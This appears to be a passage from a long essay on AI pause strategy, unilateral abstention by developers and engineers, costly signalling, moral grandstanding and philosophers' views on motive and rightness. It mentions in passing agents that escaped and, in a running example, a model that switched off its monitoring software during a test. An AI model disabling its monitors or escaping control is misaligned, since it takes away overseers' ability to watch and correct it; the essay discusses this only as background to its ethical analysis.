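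Resignations may have had more effect. *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, attributes the industry's "reckoning" that autumn to both the escaped agents and the researchers who resigned. Because the escapes and resignations happened close together, nobody can say how much the resignations would have achieved on their own.

### The dispute over SURA

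In March 2026, Scott Alexander thought that almost nobody wanted a unilateral pause. In his comic dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps proposing a deal with China, and an opponent keeps attacking him for wanting America to stop alone. The dialogue quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which wanted a treaty that China would sign, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said the goal was not for any one country to stop and fall behind. The supporter promises to criticise anyone who really does want a unilateral pause.

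By autumn Alexander thought he had found people who wanted to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. *Against SURA* criticises them for having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander says that on this view even employees who work on alignment at a company they think is morally better than its competitors should quit.

Alexander calls working for a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. He thinks Plan A is best but will probably fail, so Plan C works in many of the futures in which humanity survives. In those futures, the companies that worry most about safety get ahead of the rest, pause among themselves shortly before AI becomes superintelligent, and use their lead to make it safe. If the people who worry most have already left, nobody will be there to carry out Plan C.

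Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may well fail, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone followed it. But he thinks one more resignation could help both plans, because it would warn the public and the company would still have other careful employees. He and Alexander disagree about whether the next resignation makes Plan C less likely to work.

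Both could be right. If five safety researchers leave a team of a hundred, politicians gain five witnesses and the team can probably manage without them, but it can't if ninety leave. Alexander is criticising advice addressed to everyone who shares these worries, so he has reason to consider what would happen if they all followed it. But an employee deciding whether to resign needs to know how many others are leaving. Mowshowitz says few people hold the full version of SURA, which makes a mass departure less likely.

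They also disagree about how good Plan C is. Alexander puts the overall risk of doom at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work at least 90% of the time. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of doom could reasonably be above 90%, because companies may carry out their safety plans badly, or succeed in aligning AI and then use it disastrously.

Suppose a campaign for SURA raises the chance of a global pause from 10% to 15%, that such a pause works 95% of the time, and that the campaign cuts Plan C's chance of success by a tenth. If Plan C would otherwise have worked 75% of the time, humanity's chance of survival falls from 77% to about 72%. But for people who expect Plan C to work only 10% of the time, the same campaign raises the chance of survival from about 18% to 22%, because damaging a plan that will probably fail loses little.

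One reason to doubt Alexander's 90% is the lead that Plan C requires. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Even that lead may be too much to expect, since the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spare. As under Bostrom's plan, the companies would also have to stop just when launching was most profitable.

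Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Plan C has a gentler tone than the cruder view that America should race to dominate everyone else, but he thinks the two amount to the same thing, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build something dangerous before the bad side does.

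Buterin draws on Alexander's own earlier advice to prefer "asymmetric weapons", methods such as reasoned debate that work better for people who are right. Symmetric weapons, such as violence and propaganda, work equally well for everyone. On this account, a race to superintelligence is a symmetric weapon, because winning takes chips and talent rather than good values. Buterin wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every group that trusted its own values raced, the result would be the race Alexander wants to prevent.

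*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says he wants a bargain too. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. But if nobody will agree to either, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

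Alexander and Buterin therefore disagree about whether people may act on their own belief that they are the better side once bargaining has failed. Buterin's rule is too strict if it never allows this, because a country under attack would have to treat its invader's confidence as equal to its own. But AI companies have less reason for confidence than Ukrainians do, because anyone can see who invaded, while a company that thinks it is the most careful is judging its own work.

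Alexander's comparisons also leave out an unusual feature of the AI race. Many people who fear superintelligence think that building it is itself the dangerous act, whoever does it. The Ukrainian army, by contrast, does not risk killing everyone on Earth by fighting, and a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them.

Pace offers comparisons that include this danger. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, once it has stopped the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

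The answer in Pace's story is easy because Mexico has a government that can stop both groups. If the racers are American companies, the US government can stop them too, and the story is a good reason for it to restrain all of them. The story is less helpful when the racers are the United States and China, since nobody has the power to force either one to stop. Alexander's comparison with nuclear weapons fits that race better.

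### Pausing on conditions

Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause that one company begins alone but abandons if nobody follows. The company would halt its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller experiments meant to make models more capable. Its researchers would move to alignment or to improving existing products, so the company would keep its staff and its income. It would define the pause itself at first, then adapt the definition as other companies and countries joined.

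A plan like this does less harm if it fails. In the earlier example, leaving for good raised the risk from 10% to 12% if nobody followed. If a failed pause of a few months raised it only to 10.5%, and a successful one still reduced it to 4%, the company should try pausing whenever the chance of success was above about 8%. The threshold would be even lower if the company improved its safety work during the pause.

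However, rivals might be less likely to join a shorter pause. A company that knows its competitor will resume training in three months can wait, and may use that time to overtake it. Irving's plan is attractive only if shortening the pause reduces the losses from failure more than it reduces the chance of success.

The alternative is to promise first and stop later. The AI researcher David Krueger, who spoke at protests in favour of a pause, proposed that company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. Nobody would have to stop without assurance, but Irving disputes that this makes the plan easier to accept than his own. He says such a promise commits a company to acting on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies tend not to do. They find it easier to decide what their own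 teams will work on next month.

Alexander would prefer a company to stay in the race until it has an agreement, while Irving thinks stopping first may be a more practical way to get one. Irving's plan also needs some judgement, because before resuming, the company has to decide whether its rivals have really paused. But it can watch them for a few months first, and a mistake would end one trial rather than break a treaty.

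A promise to slow down can also be too easy to make if it depends on what others do. In June 2026 Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did the same as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would refuse. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar complaint that month in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, which described the company as talking about an option it was unlikely ever to take.

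This objection is strongest when the condition includes every company in the world. A developer could instead promise to stop if its three closest competitors did, and publish what it would count as stopping. Other companies might gain on these four, but outsiders could tell whether the condition had been met and whether the developer had kept its promise.

The Tribune raises the possibility that such an agreement would be hard to make under US antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors to limit production. That would favour Irving's approach, because a company that stops alone makes no agreement with its competitors. It could also favour legislation, since companies that obey a law aren't forming a cartel.

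### Staying in to raise standards

Amodei defends building advanced AI on the grounds that the danger depends on how people build it. Since many organisations can build it, he thinks a careful company can do more good by changing how the others behave than by abstaining. He calls this a "race to the top", in which the company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers then pushes its rivals to copy them.

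His best example is recruitment. He says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates mention the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much recruits care.

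Rivals could plausibly copy a company's practices to compete for engineers, but the evidence for this is one executive's account of his own company's influence. The effect should also be strongest for practices that require little sacrifice. A rival that keeps losing engineers might publish more safety research to attract them. It would be much less willing to delay its best model for six months, because the delay could drive away more engineers than it attracted.

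CA23 criticizes Anthropic's strategy as deeply flawed, but concedes that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. These concessions are more persuasive coming from a critic. If the influence on policy made a joint pause much more likely, it would be a good reason not to stop.

The main objection is that a company can't compete on standards without also competing on capabilities. Anthropic has to build models that compete with the best to attract the engineers and customers who give it influence. Mowshowitz says this leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better standards. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks Anthropic's own standards are woefully inadequate.

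He also points out that Anthropic could race to the top from second place. The objection is useful because it separates taking part from leading. A company slightly behind the leader could still hire excellent researchers and publish its methods, without showing others what the next level of capability looked like. It would lose some customers and perhaps some attention from politicians, but if Anthropic mainly wants to raise standards, it should be willing to accept much of that loss. But Plan C requires the careful companies to be ahead.

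### Rivals who learn from the leader

Many Americans who oppose a unilateral stop are thinking of China. How much an American stop would slow Chinese developers depends on how much of their progress comes from published American research, from training their models on the outputs of American ones (a method called distillation), and from their own discoveries.

If every American company stopped, a Chinese developer nine months behind would catch up in about nine months, whether it relied entirely on copying or made its own discoveries. It would then keep advancing only if it made its own discoveries, since it would have nothing left to copy. The two cases would look much the same from Washington for most of those nine months, so a closing gap would not show that the stop had failed.

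Most developers probably both copy others and do their own research. Even one that copied a great deal might learn to do its own research once it had to, since it would still have its engineers and chips. An American stop could therefore slow the race for a year or two without ending it. Whether the delay was worthwhile would depend on what researchers learned during it and what the United States gave up by stopping.

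By stopping now, the United States would give up its lead, which it can use only once. If it stops for nine months now, it can't use the same nine months later, when its models are closer to superintelligence and safety researchers might learn more from them. This argument against stopping now is weaker if researchers can already learn a lot from today's models, as Amodei thinks they can.

China might also choose to stop. Krueger said China had shown more interest than the United States in slowing and regulating AI. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue argues that a country losing a race has more reason to want a pause. That reason would weaken if an American stop allowed China to catch up. An agreement might be easier to reach while the United States was still ahead and could offer to give up its advantage.

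### The most optimistic developer decides

Even if every developer cared only about the good of humanity, they would build too often if each decided alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so his colleagues' caution doesn't keep the discovery secret.

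Suppose a system is too dangerous to build, and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. With only one developer, the chance that someone builds it is 10%. With five developers who judge independently, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. With ten, it is about 65%, even if none of them is reckless or greedy.

Real developers hire from the same universities and read the same research, so they will often make the same mistakes, and the judgements of ten companies may amount to only three or four independent ones. But there is also reason to expect developers to be more optimistic than is assumed in these figures, because people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build rarely found companies to build it.

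A developer can partly correct for the curse by treating the others' decisions as evidence. If four companies have examined similar information and decided not to build, the fifth should consider that it may have missed something, just as the winner of an auction should wonder why everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position share their evidence, or defer to the group's judgement even when they disagree with it.

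This advice is harder to apply to a race that is already under way. If five companies are building, their decisions are weak evidence that they think it is safe, because some may be building only out of fear of the others. To follow the advice, the companies would have to tell one another their honest estimates of the risk, and each would have a commercial reason to understate its own.

The unilateralist's curse affects building more than stopping. A company that is too pessimistic and stops alone doesn't stop anyone else, so its mistake removes at most one competitor. That changes when any party can stop all the others. If either the United States or China could halt the chips in every data centre, the more pessimistic government would decide whether anyone could build. That would protect people from one government's optimism, but either government could also keep the ban in place after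 the danger had passed, out of excessive caution or to stop the other from getting ahead.

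## Signalling, virtue signalling and moral grandstanding

Developers who might stop together can't observe one another's intentions, so they have to infer them from actions. In economics and biology, a signal is an act that informs observers about a hidden trait, and the term doesn't imply pretence the way an accusation of virtue signalling does. Philosophers have defined a stricter version of that accusation, moral grandstanding, which covers only part of what critics of abstainers complain about.

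### How refusing can reveal a commitment

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed how a degree could raise someone's pay even if it taught nothing useful. Employers can't see how capable an applicant is, but if capable people find studying easier, a degree is worth pursuing mainly for them, so employers can treat it as evidence of ability. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi made a similar argument about extravagant features such as the peacock's tail, which a sickly bird could not sustain. Such signals don't have to be intentional. A peacock doesn't mean to communicate anything, and a student who takes a degree because she loves Latin gives employers the same information as one who wants the salary.

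Refusing AI work can be a costly signal of this kind, an act that conveys information because people who lack the trait would find it too expensive. Suppose some engineers at an AI company are committed, meaning that they really object to the work, and the rest are not. Anyone who refuses gives up pay and prospects worth 8. A committed engineer would have found the work distressing, by an amount worth 5, so on balance refusing costs her only 3. These are the results of refusing when being believed sincere is worth 5, and when fame raises that to 10:

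| Engineer | Cost of refusing | Result if belief is worth 5 | Result if belief is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 3 | +2 | +7 |
| Uncommitted | 8 | −3 | +2 |

When the reward for refusing is 5, only committed engineers refuse, so observers can infer commitment from a refusal. When it is 10, uncommitted engineers refuse too, so observers can't tell from a refusal whether an engineer is committed.

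A refusal is informative only if uncommitted engineers lose more by refusing than committed ones do. If every engineer lost 4 by refusing, they would all refuse for a reward of 5. Observers will misjudge who is committed if something besides commitment reduces the loss. An engineer who cares nothing about the danger, but has already made a fortune from the company's shares, might lose only 3 by leaving.

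Fame also does less to weaken refusal as evidence of commitment if the public is sceptical. Suppose 20 of the company's 100 engineers are committed, and the reward for refusing is 10 multiplied by the chance that a refuser is sincere. All 20 refuse, and so do five of the other 80. Now 80% of refusers are sincere, so the reward is 8. That only matches what an uncommitted engineer loses by refusing, so no more of them refuse. Refusing is still fairly good evidence of commitment. It would become worthless if the reward were much larger or didn't depend on being believed, as when a publisher will pay anyone with a dramatic story.

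A sacrifice also tells observers nothing if they don't know about it, as when Tomas's colleagues assumed that he had a better offer.

### Virtue signalling as an accusation

In *Is Virtue Signalling a Perversion of Morality?*, the philosopher Neil Levy writes that accusing someone of virtue signalling is accusing them of a kind of hypocrisy. He mentions that the Manhattan Institute has made the accusation against climate activists, and the author Bjorn Lomborg against vegetarianism. Vegetarianism resembles refusing to build AI in that both involve giving something up.

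The accusation of virtue signalling often fits acts that are poor signals in Spence's sense, such as the AI executives' calls for a slower pace. Uncommitted people can make such statements as easily as committed ones, so the statements are almost no evidence of anyone's virtue. A critic who calls a statement virtue signalling may be objecting to this lack of evidence.

An accusation of signalling is easy to make but hard to check because it concerns a private motive. In *Virtue signaling and moral progress*, Evan Westra defends virtue signalling but warns that people can use the label to silence legitimate moral concerns. Flowerree and Satta (2024) argue in *Moral Grandstanding and Norms of Moral Discourse* that judging others to be grandstanding usually shows a lack of intellectual humility. They would rather people discussed the reasons a speaker gives and whether her actions show respect.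 That is good advice for anyone deciding whether AI is dangerous, but it is less useful to a developer deciding whether a rival will keep its promise, because the developer needs to know the rival's intentions.

### What counts as grandstanding

The philosophers Tosi and Warmke (2016), in *Moral Grandstanding*, describe two features of the clearest cases:

1. The speaker wants other people to think that she is morally respectable. They call this the recognition desire.
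2. She contributes something to public moral discussion in order to satisfy that desire.

The term "grandstanding" dates back to at least 1888, when a book on baseball described players who made a catch and then rolled all over the field to impress the crowd.

Grandstanding doesn't require lying. An engineer could believe every word of her resignation letter, hope that it slows the company down, and also want readers to admire her. Tosi and Warmke accept that motives are usually mixed, so they require the desire for recognition to be strong enough that she would be disappointed to learn that nobody thought better of her for it. Most people would be a little disappointed by that, so this test probably counts too many people as grandstanders. Tosi and Warmke also have a stricter requirement, that the desire must largely explain why she spoke.

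Wanting respect isn't always vain. A review of the book *Grandstanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that someone can want her peers to see her as morally respectable without wanting to seem better than they are, and that she can have legitimate reasons to value their respect. A safety researcher whose colleagues think she has no principles will find it hard to get them to act on her warnings.

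On this definition, only what people say or write can be grandstanding. Ines was grandstanding when she wrote about conscience in her letter, because she wanted to be famous for it. Her refusal to run the system was a separate act. Tomas said nothing, so he couldn't have been grandstanding, even if he had hoped for applause.

### The case against grandstanding

Tosi and Warmke think that public moral discussion exists to improve people's moral beliefs or make the world better, and that grandstanding interferes with this.

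Moral grandstanding can make listeners cynical. Once they notice that many people talk about morality to look good, they may also doubt people who are sincere. Tosi and Warmke cite psychological research suggesting that people already overestimate how self-serving others are, so a few grandstanders could damage trust in everyone.

Grandstanding can also escalate. In an example from Tosi and Warmke's "Moral Grandstanding", Ann says that a senator should be publicly censured. Biff replies that anyone who really cared about justice would want the senator removed from office, and Cal suggests criminal charges. Nobody has learned anything new about what the senator did, but Biff and Cal each see themselves as more committed to justice than most people, so they have to demand more than Ann did to keep that position. Others compete by displaying outrage. When they do this constantly, listeners find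 it harder to tell when outrage is justified, and harder to feel it in those cases.

This competition can polarize groups. Tosi and Warmke draw on Cass Sunstein's finding that people who already lean one way tend to hold more extreme views after a discussion. Grandstanders add to this effect by trying to outdo one another. Outsiders then hear mostly extreme claims and may conclude that moral discussion is nasty.

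Tosi and Warmke add that grandstanders take advantage of everyone else. Moral discussion is useful because most people speak to inform or persuade, and grandstanders benefit from this while using the discussion to promote themselves.

They accept that grandstanding sometimes does good, for example by attracting followers to a neglected cause or giving a divided group a position to unite around. They conclude only that there is a strong presumption against it. Their evidence for the harms comes mostly from general findings about how groups behave, which make the harms plausible but don't show how large they are.

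### Levy's and Westra's replies

Levy's main reply, in *Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous* (2020), is that moral statements provide evidence. Listeners learn from them how many people hold a view and how confident those people are, and both facts bear on whether the view is true. Someone who repeats what four others have said offers no new argument, but listeners learn that a fifth person holds the view.

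Suppose you have no idea whether a training run is too dangerous, and each of your colleagues judges such things correctly 60% of the time. If five of them independently say it is too dangerous, you should be about 88% sure they are right. If four are only echoing the first, you should be 60% sure. People who speak to impress an audience are more likely to echo that audience, so grandstanding weakens the evidence Levy values, although it doesn't always destroy it.

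Westra defends virtue signalling even where it provides no evidence about what is right. He argues that many bad practices survive because of social norms, which people follow when they believe that most of their group follows them and thinks everyone should. Better arguments may not change such a practice. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain, gentlemen fought duels that they knew were foolish and immoral. The night before he was killed in a duel, one of them wrote a will asking God to pardon him for taking part. Following the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, Westra thinks duelling died out when gentlemen who fought duels began to lose their peers' respect.

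Virtue signallers can help change what people expect of one another. A few sincere campaigners propose a new standard, and people who want to look good repeat it and shame those who break it. A much larger public then infers that the rules have changed. Westra thinks truly virtuous people are too rare to spread a norm without this help. He also expects audiences to limit the signallers' excesses, because people lose respect for hypocrites and those who make wild claims. Beliefs may change later, since people find it easier to accept a moral argument when acting on it no longer makes them look odd.

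His main example is the campaign to make people ashamed of flying, which coincided with a fall in air travel in several countries. The decline is weak evidence of a lasting norm, since worldwide air travel in 2024 exceeded its pre-pandemic level.

In *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, Fanciullo and Hill reply to both Levy and Westra that virtue signalling supports moral discussion only insofar as it is a case of what they call norm signalling. If so, a person who condemns duelling because she hates it could tell others about the new standard just as well as a person who wants to be admired. This is a good objection to praising the vain motive. But Westra can still say that vanity gets more people to speak, and that a norm needs many people to support it.

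### From talk to refusing work

Most of these arguments are about talk, which requires much less sacrifice than refusing work. Biff needed only a sentence to outdo Ann, but an engineer whose colleague had given up half her salary would have to give up more than half of his own to outdo her. Escalation is therefore less likely among people who refuse, although their published statements can still escalate from "I can't do this work" to "no decent person could".

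The concern about cynicism applies more easily here. In the earlier example, five uncommitted engineers refused in order to share the admiration that the 20 committed ones had earned. If journalists exposed the five, the public might stop believing the 20 as well.

Refusing can also divide people in a way that talk doesn't. If the engineers who are most worried about AI all leave, those who stay hear fewer objections, and those who leave spend more time with people who agree with them. Each group may then become more extreme, even if everyone acted sincerely and nobody was competing for admiration.

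The evidence that Levy describes should be stronger when people refuse to build advanced AI than when they only speak against it, because few people would give up a good job just to echo a colleague. But observers can't assume that everyone who stays disagrees with those who refuse. Some agree about the danger but need the salary, or think they can do more good by staying.

Refusals could also spread a norm better than talk, because a norm depends on what people do as well as what they say others should do. Suppose an engineer privately thinks a project is reckless but fears her colleagues would find her self-righteous if she declined to join. If several people she respects have already declined, she has less reason to fear that judgment. But a few refusals in a large company could have the opposite effect, because if three engineers out of a thousand resign, the others also learn that 997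 stayed.

### An experiment on signals of trust

*Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether punishing selfishness signals that a person can be trusted. The theory uses the same logic as Spence's. Trustworthy people are more likely to lose little by punishing, for example because they have more allies to protect them from retaliation, so seeing someone punish gives observers some evidence that the person is trustworthy.

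The researchers recruited pairs of people online to play two games for money. In the first, a player could share money with a stranger, and an unaffected onlooker could pay to punish him if he didn't. The onlooker then played a second game with a partner who could take his behaviour in the first into account. The partner decided how much money to send the onlooker, the researchers tripled it, and the onlooker decided how much to return. In the first game, some participants could punish, some could help by sharing, and some could do both, with different groups of people.

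The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between people who punished or helped and people who could have done so but didn't:

| What the person did | Pairs | Extra money the partner sent | Extra money the person returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punished, when only punishing was possible | 397 | 16 | 8 |
| Punished, when helping was also possible | 393 | 4 | no reliable difference |
| Helped, when only helping was possible | 409 | 39 | 25 |
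| Helped, when punishing was also possible | 393 | 37 | 22 |

When punishing was the only option, partners trusted punishers more, and punishers were in fact more trustworthy. When people could also help, punishing was a very weak sign of trustworthiness, and people punished less often (30% of the time instead of 41%).

That drop suggests that people punish partly for their reputation and punish less when they have a better way to look good. But some may have felt that they had already done their share by helping. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, a later study, provides more direct evidence about the effect of an audience. People spent more on both punishing and helping when somebody else would see what they did, and the increase was larger for helping.

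Neither experiment can show why a particular person punished. A group may punish more when it has an audience even though many of its members would also have punished in private. Jordan and colleagues also say that punishers needn't be consciously signalling. They may simply be angry, and their anger may still be good evidence that they would treat a partner fairly.

Nobody in these experiments refused a job, so the experiments offer only an analogy with abstention. The analogy suggests that observers learn less from a weak signal when the person could have sent a stronger one. An engineer who condemns her employer but keeps working on its most dangerous project is a little like a player who punished but chose not to help. The comparison would be unfair if she stayed to repair the monitoring software, because staying might then be her way of helping.

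How someone decides may also be informative. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, found that people who helped without first checking what they would lose by it were more trustworthy than those who checked. The same was not true of people who punished. Nobody knows whether refusing dangerous work is more like helping or punishing. If it is more like helping, an engineer who turns down a job without asking about the salary gives stronger evidence of trustworthiness than one who asks first.

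In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) studied how cooperation changes when punishers profit. In their first experiment (950 participants), players could keep $20 or split it with another person. Players who knew an onlooker would earn a bonus for punishing them shared less often than players with no onlooker. Unpaid onlookers made no difference to sharing. In a second experiment, sharing fell as soon as paid punishers arrived, before they had punished anyone.

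Alam and Rai think the bonus left players unsure whether punishers cared about fairness or money. Fame could create the same doubt about a refuser. But the players also had reason to fear that paid punishers would fine them even if they shared, and much of the bonus's harm disappeared when the rules prevented such fines. The public has no such fear of an engineer who resigns, so fame may weaken her signal less than the bonus weakened the punishers'.

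### A survey of people who want moral status

In *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues (2019) asked people about their motives, whereas Jordan and colleagues inferred motives from behaviour. The study tested a theory that Tosi and Warmke, both members of the research team, had proposed. It consisted of six surveys with about 6,800 participants in total, including students, online workers and samples matched to the US population.

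The researchers asked participants why they talk about moral and political issues. They looked for two status-seeking motives, prestige (wanting to be respected and admired) and dominance (wanting to shame or overpower opponents). People who reported stronger motives of either kind also tended to have status-seeking personalities and more moral and political conflict in their daily lives.

These results support the idea that some people use moral talk to gain status and that people differ in how much they want to. They don't establish that grandstanding causes conflict. In two of the surveys, researchers questioned people again after a week or a month, but they never assigned anyone to grandstand. A quarrelsome temperament might explain both the motive to grandstand and the conflict.

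The surveys also depend on people knowing their own motives and admitting them, and someone who badly wants to seem virtuous has a reason to deny it. Even if everyone answered honestly, a high score would show a person's general tendency, not why she wrote a particular letter. Grubbs and colleagues compare grandstanding to lying in this respect. Two people can say the same false sentence when only one means to deceive. Similarly, two engineers could publish identical resignation letters when only one wants applause.

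The participants also gave nothing up. A person who scores high might post about AI every day but never leave a well-paid job, so the surveys can't show how common status-seeking is among people who do leave.

### When a precaution is also a signal

An abstention can be both a precaution and a signal. If a company delays a training run and uses the time to repair its security, the repair protects people whether or not anyone is watching. The delay may also show rivals that the company will give up revenue for safety. Even Ines took a real precaution, since her colleagues repaired the monitor while the company struggled to replace her.

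A critic who says that a pause is only signalling therefore has to show that it made nothing safer, either directly or by leading others to act more safely. Showing that the pause had an audience is not enough, because a pause sometimes works by changing what others believe.

The assurance game between two states is an example. When the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a state should stop if it thinks the chance of its rival secretly continuing is less than one in three. Suppose it puts that chance at one in two. A promise to stop wouldn't help, because a rival that meant to race would make the same promise. The rival then halts a large training run for six weeks and lets inspectors confirm it. Rivals that mean to stop would always do this, but rivals that mean to race would do it only 40% of the time, because they have more to lose by falling behind.

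Out of 100 such rivals, all 50 that mean to stop would halt the run, and so would 20 of the 50 that mean to race. So the chance that a rival that has halted will secretly continue is 20 in 70, or about 29%, which is low enough for the state to stop too. If 60% of the racers halted instead, the chance would be about 38%, and the state should keep building. The signal works only if halting sets a rival back enough to deter most of those that intend to race.

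A secret halt would have given the rival's researchers the same six weeks, but it couldn't have persuaded the other state to stop. Publicising a pause is therefore poor evidence of vanity. A developer that wants its competitors to stop needs them to believe that it will stop, but it doesn't need them to admire it. Even if they thought it was acting only out of fear of lawsuits, they could still have enough assurance to stop too.

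## Whether a self-regarding motive makes abstaining wrong

Suppose a journalist publishes Ines's diary, and it proves that she refused to work on the training run only to be admired. She had read about the test in which the model switched off its monitoring software, and it bored her. Readers will think less of her, but the diary doesn't establish that she was wrong to refuse or that the model was never dangerous.

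### Mill and Kant on doing right for a poor reason

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), separated the rightness of an act from the worth of the person who does it. Someone who saves a drowning stranger does the right thing, whether from duty or in the hope of a reward. By this standard, Ines doesn't deserve much admiration for refusing, but she was right to do so, because her colleagues repaired the monitor during the three months the company lost.

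A clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, objected that motives sometimes affect rightness. He imagined a tyrant who saves an enemy from drowning in order to torture him. Mill replied that this act is different from an ordinary rescue, because saving the man is only the first step of torturing him. He distinguished the intention, what a person wills to do, from the motive, the feeling that makes her will it. He held that rightness depends on the intention, and that the motive, "when it makes no difference in the act, makes none in the morality".

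If Ines had resigned to sell details of the faulty monitor to criminals, her resignation would have been the first step of a crime. But she intended only to withhold her work and tell people she was doing so, as a sincere engineer might have done.

Mill expected people who abstain on moral grounds to know that the kind of act they are avoiding would do harm if people generally did it. Ines could probably pass this test, since she understands why the model is dangerous, even though she doesn't care.

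Kant reached a similar verdict in his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because his business depends on it. The shopkeeper does what duty requires but doesn't do it from duty, so his honesty has no moral worth. Kant also thought that when a desire for honour happens to lead people to serve the common good, it "deserves praise and encouragement, but not esteem". Ines fits this description almost exactly, so Kant would judge her less harshly than most readers of her diary would.

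In his view, someone who helps others because she enjoys making them happy is on the same footing as the lover of honour. An engineer who refused out of sympathy for the people the model might hurt would therefore earn no more esteem than Ines, which is difficult to believe.

Mill and Kant could disagree about whether Ines was right to refuse, for a reason unrelated to her motive. If the company had replaced her the next morning, her refusal would have achieved nothing, and Mill would have found it harder to call it right. Kant would have asked whether she had a duty to refuse, regardless of the result.

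### Scanlon on permissibility and meaning

In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, a review of a book by T. M. Scanlon, the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. The tyrant's reason is contemptible, but morality still required him to spare the man.

Scanlon explains such cases by separating whether someone may do something from how well she decided to do it. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), a military commander asks the prime minister whether he may bomb a munitions factory, knowing that the raid will kill some civilians nearby. The prime minister should consider the factory's military importance and how many people would die. It would be absurd for her to answer that it depends on whether the commander would be aiming at the civilians' deaths. Similarly, if Ines asks a friend whether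 she may refuse to work on the model, the friend should ask about the monitor and about anyone who might suffer if she left, but not about her hopes of being on television, which don't bear on the answer.

Scanlon borrows another example from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and looks forward to his death. That is a serious fault in her, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for a doctor with better intentions to come on duty. Likewise, if vanity made it wrong for Ines to refuse, she would have to keep training a model that can switch off its monitor, and wait for a more sincere colleague to refuse instead.

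Ines's motive does affect what Scanlon (2008) calls the "meaning" of her action. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, quotes his definition of an action's meaning as the "significance, for the agent and others" of being willing to act for a particular reason. Ines knew about something that might hurt her colleagues and was interested only in the publicity. They could reasonably stop trusting her or end their friendship with her, which is roughly what Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions*, means by blame. But they have no reason to wish she had stayed at work.

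Pomona College's *Scanlon on Intentions* (2019) describes another of Scanlon's examples, in which a man telephones his sick grandfather only to stop his mother nagging. The man should still call, but with a better attitude. Likewise, Ines should refuse and should also care about the danger. However, Scanlon thinks people can't choose what to see as a reason, so although Ines can decide whether to refuse, she can't decide to find the test result frightening. This is partly why he says that someone who does the right thing for the wrong reason acts permissibly.

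Lillehammer doubts that an act's permissibility is always independent of its motive. Suppose I tell your friends about your failure in a talent contest just to humiliate you. My aim is part of what makes this an act of humiliation, and he thinks that is enough to explain why it is wrong. The objection would apply if Ines had published the test result to humiliate the colleague who wrote the monitor. It doesn't apply to her actual case, because wanting admiration isn't part of what makes something a refusal.

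Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, argues that the examples Thomson and Scanlon rely on contain confounding factors, and that intentions can affect permissibility in cases without them. The dying patient's need may be one such factor, since he needs the drug so badly that hardly any fact about the doctor could make it wrong to give it to him. Ines's case has the same weakness, because her refusal did so much good. A better test would be an act that people are free to do or not do, where a bad motive might be enough to make it wrong.

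### Sverdlik's case that motives can matter

In *Motive and Rightness*, Sverdlik (2011) says that people are normally free not to shake someone's hand, but that it can be wrong to refuse out of racism. Similarly, an engineer whose contract lets him turn down any project might turn one down because its leader is black.

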